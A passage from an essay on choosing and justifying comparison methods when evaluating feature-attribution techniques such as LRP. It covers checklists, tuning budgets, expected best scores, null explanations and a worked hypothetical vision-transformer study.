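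Reviewers may also influence which comparison methods authors choose. Ebiele and colleagues suspect that authors feel pressure to beat nearly every competitor in the table, which discourages them from adding a strong one. Reviewers who expect to see well-known methods could also lead authors to spend their effort on those instead of on several members of one family.

No survey here measures that pressure, but one suggests that familiarity influences which methods people use. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had picked an explanation method for a recent project. Of these, 53% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% cited popularity and 29% cited rigorous research backing. About a quarter had trouble with unclear parameter choices. The sample is small, and the respondents were choosing a method to use rather than one to compare against.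 Authors who choose comparisons for the same reasons would use the best-known configuration of each family, whether or not it performs well.

### How far the evidence carries over

The percentages from other fields don't transfer to attribution. McGreivy and Hakim could show that a competing solver was weak by running a faster one, because solvers for the same equation have a measurable error and running time. In feature selection, researchers can also check a choice by measuring how well a model predicts. An attribution method, however, is weak only on a particular metric, and a configuration that scores worse on faithfulness may score better on robustness. Attribution researchers therefore have more freedom to choose a favourable test, which could make selective comparisons more common. But several libraries now offer many attribution methods together, which makes a broad comparison easier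 than it is for fluid solvers.

The causes are more likely to carry over to attribution papers than the numbers. Attribution researchers also know their own method best, face the same pressure to report a win, and compare it with methods whose scores depend on settings. In any field, the chance of a spurious win grows with the number of family members to choose from. The findings are therefore a good reason to check attribution papers for weak configurations, but they can't show how many papers have them.

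A direct answer would need a survey that records which member of a family each paper ran, how the authors chose it and whether they tuned it, and no such survey seems to exist for attribution methods. LATEC's table of 18 earlier studies provides part of this information by listing methods. Sarpong and Commey reviewed 105 works, 56 of which introduce methods, but chose them to fill out a taxonomy, so the collection can't show what is typical.

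Language models could partly automate these surveys. *LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark for tracing which earlier methods a paper tests against, includes instructions for automatically extracting a paper's competitors. The instructions exclude methods that appear only as background and variants of the paper's own method, which avoids the ambiguity in the count by Keane and colleagues. But the output is a list of cited papers, so a study that ran LRP-0 and a study that ran five tuned composites could both produce a single entry, the original LRP paper from 2015.

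A survey of families of attribution rules would have to record the rule for each type of layer, the parameters, any canonization, the number of configurations tried, and the reference input for methods that use one. Reviewers would need to read appendices and code as well as the main text. They could do this by hand, because only 18% of the 617 papers in the sample of Moshkovitz and colleagues, or about 110, concern feature attribution or saliency maps. If half of those used an untuned configuration, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points.

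## How to choose and justify a comparison set

Readers can judge a comparison set only if the authors explain how they chose it. In the survey by Király and colleagues, few authors who left out a state-of-the-art competitor gave a reason. Under published standards, authors should already report some of this missing information.

### What existing standards ask for

Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) present *REFORMS*, a 32-item checklist for research that uses a machine learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They ask authors to describe their tuning and to justify that they compared their models with appropriate baselines, meaning competing models. The checklist doesn't cover research that develops new machine learning methods, although they think parts of it could be useful there. Authors who propose an attribution method could adopt it, but they would still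 have to decide what "appropriate" means when the competitor is a family with thousands of configurations.

Sarpong and Commey wrote their ten-item checklist specifically for attributions, and they offer it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It covers three areas:

- the question, including the model output, the features and the reference input
- the method, including the definition of an absent feature, the path or sampling strategy, the formal properties and the approximation error
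- the evidence, including a randomization test, at least one faithfulness metric, at least one stability metric and the known ways the method can fail

This checklist covers almost everything needed to describe a Shapley-value method, but it is less complete for LRP. Sarpong and Commey name the rule for passing scores backwards through a network as one of five choices that define an attribution method. None of the ten items covers that rule, so an LRP study could complete the checklist without naming the one it used. The checklist also treats each attribution separately, so it gives no guidance on which methods to compare.

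In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) come closer to a rule for choosing methods. They want conferences to require at least two attribution methods with different mathematical foundations when a paper evaluates the stability, faithfulness or trustworthiness of explanations. Authors who use only one method should limit their claim to that method.

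Their evidence comes from three chest X-ray classifiers. They compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 (0.777 vs. 0.699). With Grad-CAM++, another relative, DenseNet201 was more stable (0.690 vs. 0.643). ResNet50V2 was the least stable with both methods.

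Elangovan and Ting also want benchmarks to report how much a model's score varies between methods:

$$\sigma^2(M) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\bigl(S_{M,a}-\bar{S}_M\bigr)^2$$

Here $S_{M,a}$ is the stability of model $M$ under attribution method $a$, $\bar{S}_M$ is its average over methods, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of methods. The standard deviation over methods is 0.067 for InceptionV3, 0.068 for ResNet50V2, and 0.0045 for DenseNet201. Readers need the scores as well as the standard deviation, because ResNet50V2 is far less stable than InceptionV3 under both methods even though their standard deviations are nearly equal.

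Two methods are also too few to represent a family. Two near-duplicates would give a small variance even if the other members disagreed with them, and the formula can't account for that disagreement because it includes only the two methods.

### A procedure for choosing members

The procedure in the table combines these standards with inferences from the proofs and experiments on LRP and Shapley values, and with two other papers. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) explains how to account for tuning, and *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) compares attribution methods with null explanations.

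| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim, the metric and the models it covers | Inferred, because the four kinds of claim need different evidence |
| 2. Define the family and list its members | Inferred; Sarpong and Commey name many of the settings to list |
| 3. Merge members that a proof shows to be equivalent | Sarpong and Commey ask authors to cite known equivalences; the merging is inferred |
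| 4. Take at least one member from each group that behaves differently | Extends the two-method rule of Elangovan and Ting |
| 5. Add the common default, the best tuned member and a null explanation | Tuning from Dodge and colleagues, null explanations from Clark and colleagues; the default is inferred |
| 6. Fix the list before seeing results | Inferred from the effect of picking members afterwards |
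| 7. Report exclusions with reasons | Extends the request by Kapoor and colleagues to justify baselines |
| 8. Show how the conclusion changes without each member | Inferred |

Which of the later steps matters most depends on the claim. If the claim is about current practice, the most important step is to include the common default. If the claim is that a method beats the family, it is to include the best tuned member. If the claim is about every member, it is to cover the groups.

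Authors can list the members of a family by describing the choices that define them, without naming every configuration. For LRP, they can give the propagation rules, the range of each parameter, the groups of layers that may have different rules, the treatment of attention and whether canonization is an option. For example, "gamma between 0 and 10 in each of four layer groups" describes a very large number of configurations in one line.

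Before merging two methods proved equivalent, authors need to check that the proof's conditions hold for their network. LRP-0 and Gradient × Input can share a row for a plain ReLU network but need separate rows for a transformer with GELU. Approximation error can also make one method look like two. KernelSHAP, for instance, matches the exact Shapley values only in expectation, so two runs with too few samples may give different attributions.

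Sarpong and Commey suggest that before reporting a disagreement between methods, researchers check that the methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, and that they use the same reference and definition of an absent feature. They also suggest measuring each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. In one of their illustrations, Integrated Gradients with 200 steps differs by less than 1% from a run with 2,000. Authors can use the same checks to decide whether two members really differ.

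Where no proof exists, a pilot run on a few dozen images can show which members of the family produce similar heatmaps. How to group the rules still depends on the claim, so a study of negative evidence may have to distinguish between rules whose heatmaps look alike on most images.

Authors can commit to a list of methods by saving a dated file with its members, the metric settings and the images. The metric settings belong in the file because they can also decide which method wins, even under an average such as the Mean Resilience Rank. Herrmann and colleagues argue that researchers present most empirical machine learning work as confirmatory when they should treat it as exploratory. Authors who add a competitor after seeing results can follow this advice by marking its row as a later addition.

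The last step is easiest to see with numbers. Pahde and colleagues tested two LRP composites on EfficientNet-B0, with and without canonization, and got faithfulness scores of 0.20, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30. Suppose a new method scores 0.285:

| LRP score left out | Average of the others | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.268 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.290 | 0.30 |
| 0.28 | 0.263 | 0.30 |
| 0.29 | 0.260 | 0.30 |
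| 0.30 | 0.257 | 0.29 |

The new method never beats the best LRP score, so the results don't support a claim that it beats the family. It beats the average LRP score in every row except the second, but a claim that it beats a typical member depends entirely on one weak configuration.

When a new method beats every member of the family, leaving one out of the comparison can't turn the win into a loss, but it can change the margin. If the margin grows from 0.01 to 0.08 without one particular member, a paper that omitted that member would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

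### Expected best score under a tuning budget

The best tuned member is hard to define because more searching usually finds a better one. Dodge and colleagues therefore report the expected best score for a given number of random trials. The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only if every trial scores at most $v$, so its probability is the single-trial probability raised to the power $n$. The expected best score is

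$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\bigl(P(V\le v)^n - P(V<v)^n\bigr)$$

where $V$ is the score of one randomly chosen configuration. Treat the four EfficientNet-B0 scores as equally likely, and allow the search to draw the same configuration more than once. With two trials, the best score is 0.20 with probability 1/16, 0.28 with probability 3/16, 0.29 with probability 5/16 and 0.30 with probability 7/16, which gives an average of 0.287.

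| LRP trials | Expected best score | Chance that a rival at 0.285 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.268 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.287 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.296 | 6% |

A rival scoring 0.285 beats the expected score of one LRP trial but loses to that of two. A paper that ran LRP once could therefore report a win that a second trial would be expected to reverse. The rival beats a single trial only half the time (last column), but the average for one trial is below 0.285 because one of the four scores is so low.

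These figures are exact if the four configurations are the whole family. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that if they are a random sample from a larger family, the same formula gives estimates that are too low on average for two or more trials. The formula lets the search draw the same configuration twice, which would seldom happen in a large family. The paper's corrected formula averages the best score over all sets of different configurations. The six possible pairs here give 0.293 instead of 0.287, so a rival at 0.29 would beat LRP's two-trial score under the first formula and lose to it under the second.

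The bias matters most when the budget is close to the number of scores in the sample. In a simulation with 25 scores for each of two text classifiers, Tang and colleagues found that the original formula put the wrong classifier ahead, on average, for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. They also found that, with samples of 50 scores and a budget of 20, 95% confidence intervals built by resampling the observed scores contained the true value only about 70% of the time. An unbiased estimate can still vary a lot between samples, so *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, by Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, compares three estimators on variance and mean squared error as well as bias.

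Authors can also lower the expected best score by adding weak configurations to the search. In the EfficientNet-B0 example, adding four configurations that each score 0.20 would lower the expected best to 0.255 for two trials and 0.279 for four. The rival at 0.285 would then beat both, although the original LRP configurations have not changed. Authors should therefore fix the search space and the number of trials in advance, and explain why they included any settings that they had reason to expect would do badly.

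New methods and their competitors often have different tuning budgets. Dodge and colleagues point out that this matters less if the method with the smaller budget wins, since tuning it more would not reverse the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. An author who tried 64 settings of a new method and one of LRP, and found that the new method won, can't tell which explanation is right.

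Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison either. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a neural network on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network did better after that. But the network took 39 seconds to train, about 25 times as long as the 1.56 seconds for logistic regression, and the two ran on different hardware. The methods also had different search spaces, and earlier users may have narrowed the range of sensible settings for a popular method. Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, so they focus on what authors should report.

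Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the limits of the search. Without the number of trials and the search limits, a reader can't tell whether "the best LRP configuration" was chosen from two configurations or 2,000.

### Null explanations

Clark and colleagues used four null explanations in their benchmark. The last column of the table is an inference about what it would mean if an attribution method scored no better than a null explanation.

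| Null explanation | How to make it | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | Draw every pixel's score uniformly between −1 and 1 | The method does no better than chance |
| Sobel filter | Measure horizontal and vertical changes in brightness | Highlighting edges is enough to get this score |
| Laplace filter | Measure second derivatives of brightness with one symmetric filter | Highlighting edges and fine detail is enough |
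| Rectified input | Use the image itself, with negative values set to zero | Highlighting bright pixels is enough |

The rectified input is a particularly relevant comparison for Gradient × Input and LRP-0, which multiply by the pixel values. If a heatmap from one of these methods scores no better than the image itself, the network's contribution hasn't improved the score.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on up to three types of model, using a benchmark of 64 × 64 images in which a classifier has to recognize shapes made of four blocks against a noisy background. The benchmark combines four classification problems with three kinds of background to make 12 scenarios, and the researchers know which pixels contain the shapes. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps and edge filters. The researchers mostly used each method's default settings,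 so tuned members of the same families might have done better.

The benchmark also penalizes methods for highlighting suppressor variables, which have no statistical relationship with the class but help the model remove noise. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus the background brightness and another contains only the background. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second pixel from the first. If the signal is 1 and the background is 0.5, the pixels are 1.5 and 0.5, and Gradient × Input gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. The second pixel should score zero under Clark and colleagues' definition.

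The model does use the second pixel, so an attribution that highlights it can be faithful. A low score on this benchmark shows that a method fails to isolate the features associated with the class, not that it misrepresents the model. The null explanations are useful even without this definition of importance, because authors can run them with any metric.

Random attribution maps show what score a metric gives by chance. One metric Clark and colleagues use is the share of total attribution that falls on the important pixels. For a random map, this share on average equals the fraction of the image that those pixels cover. Two 256-pixel shapes together cover 12.5% of a 4,096-pixel image, before smoothing widens them. A method that scored 0.15 on such an image would be barely better than chance, even if it ranked first.

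A comparison that includes a null explanation still needs the randomization test in Sarpong and Commey's checklist, because a method such as z-plus can beat random scores on localization while depending too little on what the model learned.

### Objections about cost, tuning and defaults

One objection is that no one can afford to test a whole family. The procedure doesn't require this, and random sampling can reveal a lot about a large family. If 10% of the configurations would overturn a claimed win, the chance that 29 random draws include at least one of them is

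$$1 - 0.9^{29} \approx 95\%$$

This holds whether the family has 3,000 members or 3 billion. Sampling works less well if strong configurations are rare. If only one in 1,000 would overturn the win, the comparison would need about 3,000 draws for the same probability.

Authors can also screen in stages by testing many configurations on a small set of images and running only the best ones on the full test set. The small set should not overlap with the test set, or the winner's score will partly reflect luck on those images. Screening one setting at a time is risky because settings can interact.

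*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such an interaction from training-data attribution. One method, TRAK, compresses gradients to a chosen number of dimensions and adds a regularization constant to stabilize a later matrix inversion. Earlier work had found that TRAK got worse with more dimensions. Wang and colleagues found that this happened because the regularization was too weak, and that with enough regularization, more dimensions improved the results. A screening stage that varied only the number of dimensions would have discarded the best combination.

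Their study also shows how much computation tuning can require. The standard metrics for training-data attribution check a method's predictions against models retrained on parts of the data, and this often takes hundreds or thousands of retraining runs. For one method, raising the regularization from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score, and the best settings changed with the dataset and model. Wang and colleagues therefore analysed how regularization affects the metric and derived a substitute measure for choosing the regularization value without retraining. It worked for several related methods, but it doesn't help tune settings other than regularization.

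The objection about compute applies fully only to metrics that remove features and retrain the model. It is weaker for LRP because pixel-flipping needs no retraining. No substitute measure of this kind seems to exist for choosing $\gamma$ or a composite, although Wang and colleagues show that theory can sometimes reduce the compute needed for tuning.

A second objection is that tuning fits the metric instead of finding a better explanation, because nobody has the true explanation to tune against. This is a real problem, since an LRP configuration tuned for pixel-flipping with black replacements may score well only because it suits that color. Authors can reduce the problem by tuning on one version of the metric and testing on another, with different images for each. Both versions should measure the same property, because there is no reason to expect a configuration tuned for faithfulness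 to score best on sparseness.

If a paper claims only that its method scores better than LRP on one metric, the strongest comparison is with an LRP configuration tuned for that metric. Any overfitting to the metric then favors LRP, which makes a win for the new method more convincing, as long as the new method wasn't tuned harder.

Authors who don't trust any metric enough to tune on it can report the default configuration's score and the range of scores across the family. In the EfficientNet-B0 example, LRP ranges from 0.20 to 0.30 and the new method scores 0.285, so readers can see that whether the new method beats LRP depends on the LRP configuration. Authors should also report how many configurations they tried, since trying more usually widens the range.

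The third objection is that most users run the default settings, so a comparison with a tuned LRP has little practical relevance. The premise is probably right, and it justifies using the default for a claim about current practice. It doesn't justify the claim that a method beats LRP as a family, because a user could change one setting and reverse the result. If toolboxes have different defaults, authors also need to include each widely used default or say which one they mean.

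Elangovan and Ting say that researchers have no agreed way of matching attribution methods to architectures, in reply to the argument that one well-chosen method is enough. There is also no agreed way of choosing a rule within LRP.

### An imagined study on a vision transformer

Suppose researchers develop a new attribution method and want to claim that it is more faithful than LRP on a vision transformer. This claim covers the whole LRP family, so they need to compare against a strong, tuned LRP configuration. They choose pixel-flipping as the metric, scored so that higher is better.

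The list of members combines three choices, giving 32 configurations. Linear layers have eight options: epsilon, z-plus, and both versions of the gamma rule, each at 0.25, 10 and 1,000. Attention has two options, the older LRP treatment and AttnLRP's. The heatmap can also include or leave out the relevance of positional encodings.

No known proof shows that any of the configurations are equivalent. In a pilot run, however, the gamma rule that boosts positive contributions produced almost the same heatmaps as z-plus when gamma was set to 1,000, as its mathematical limit suggests. Dropping that setting leaves 28 configurations, which the researchers divide into eight groups by how they treat attention, positional encodings and negative contributions.

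The researchers have tried 12 settings of their new method on 100 tuning images, so they run all 28 LRP configurations on the same images. Because LRP gets more tuning, extra tuning can't explain a win for the new method. They replace pixels with noise during tuning, and plan to test on 2,000 other images using blur and average colour instead.

Before running the test, they save their plan in a dated file. They will test the best configuration from each group and two defaults: AttnLRP with its published settings, and z-plus in every layer, which LATEC used for transformers. They also include random scores and a Sobel filter. Tuning and testing need at most 22,800 LRP heatmaps, compared with 56,000 for testing all 28 configurations on every test image.

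Suppose the test gives these results, and every gap is larger than the sampling error:

| Method | Blur | Average colour |
|---|---|---|
| New method | **0.41** | 0.42 |
| Best LRP configuration from tuning | 0.40 | **0.43** |
| AttnLRP, published settings | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Z-plus in every layer | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Sobel filter | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The best configurations from the other seven groups score between 0.25 and 0.39 in both tests. The new method beats both defaults under both replacements, so the researchers can claim an improvement over those two common ways of running LRP. They can't claim to beat the whole family, because the tuned configuration beats the new method when the replacement is average colour.

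Leaving out each member of the comparison set in turn shows how much the results depend on the tuned configuration. Without it, the new method would win both tests by at least 0.02. Leaving out any other LRP configuration changes neither result. If the researchers had compared only with z-plus, they could have reported a lead of 0.19 with blur, although z-plus barely beats an edge filter there.

They also have to report that they left out configurations that mix linear rules. Each of the 28 configurations uses a single rule in all its linear layers. Choosing separately among the seven remaining linear rules in each of the transformer's 12 blocks would give about 13.8 billion combinations for each treatment of attention and positional encodings, which would take too much compute to test. Even a win in both tests would therefore have supported a claim only about LRP with one linear rule throughout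 the network.
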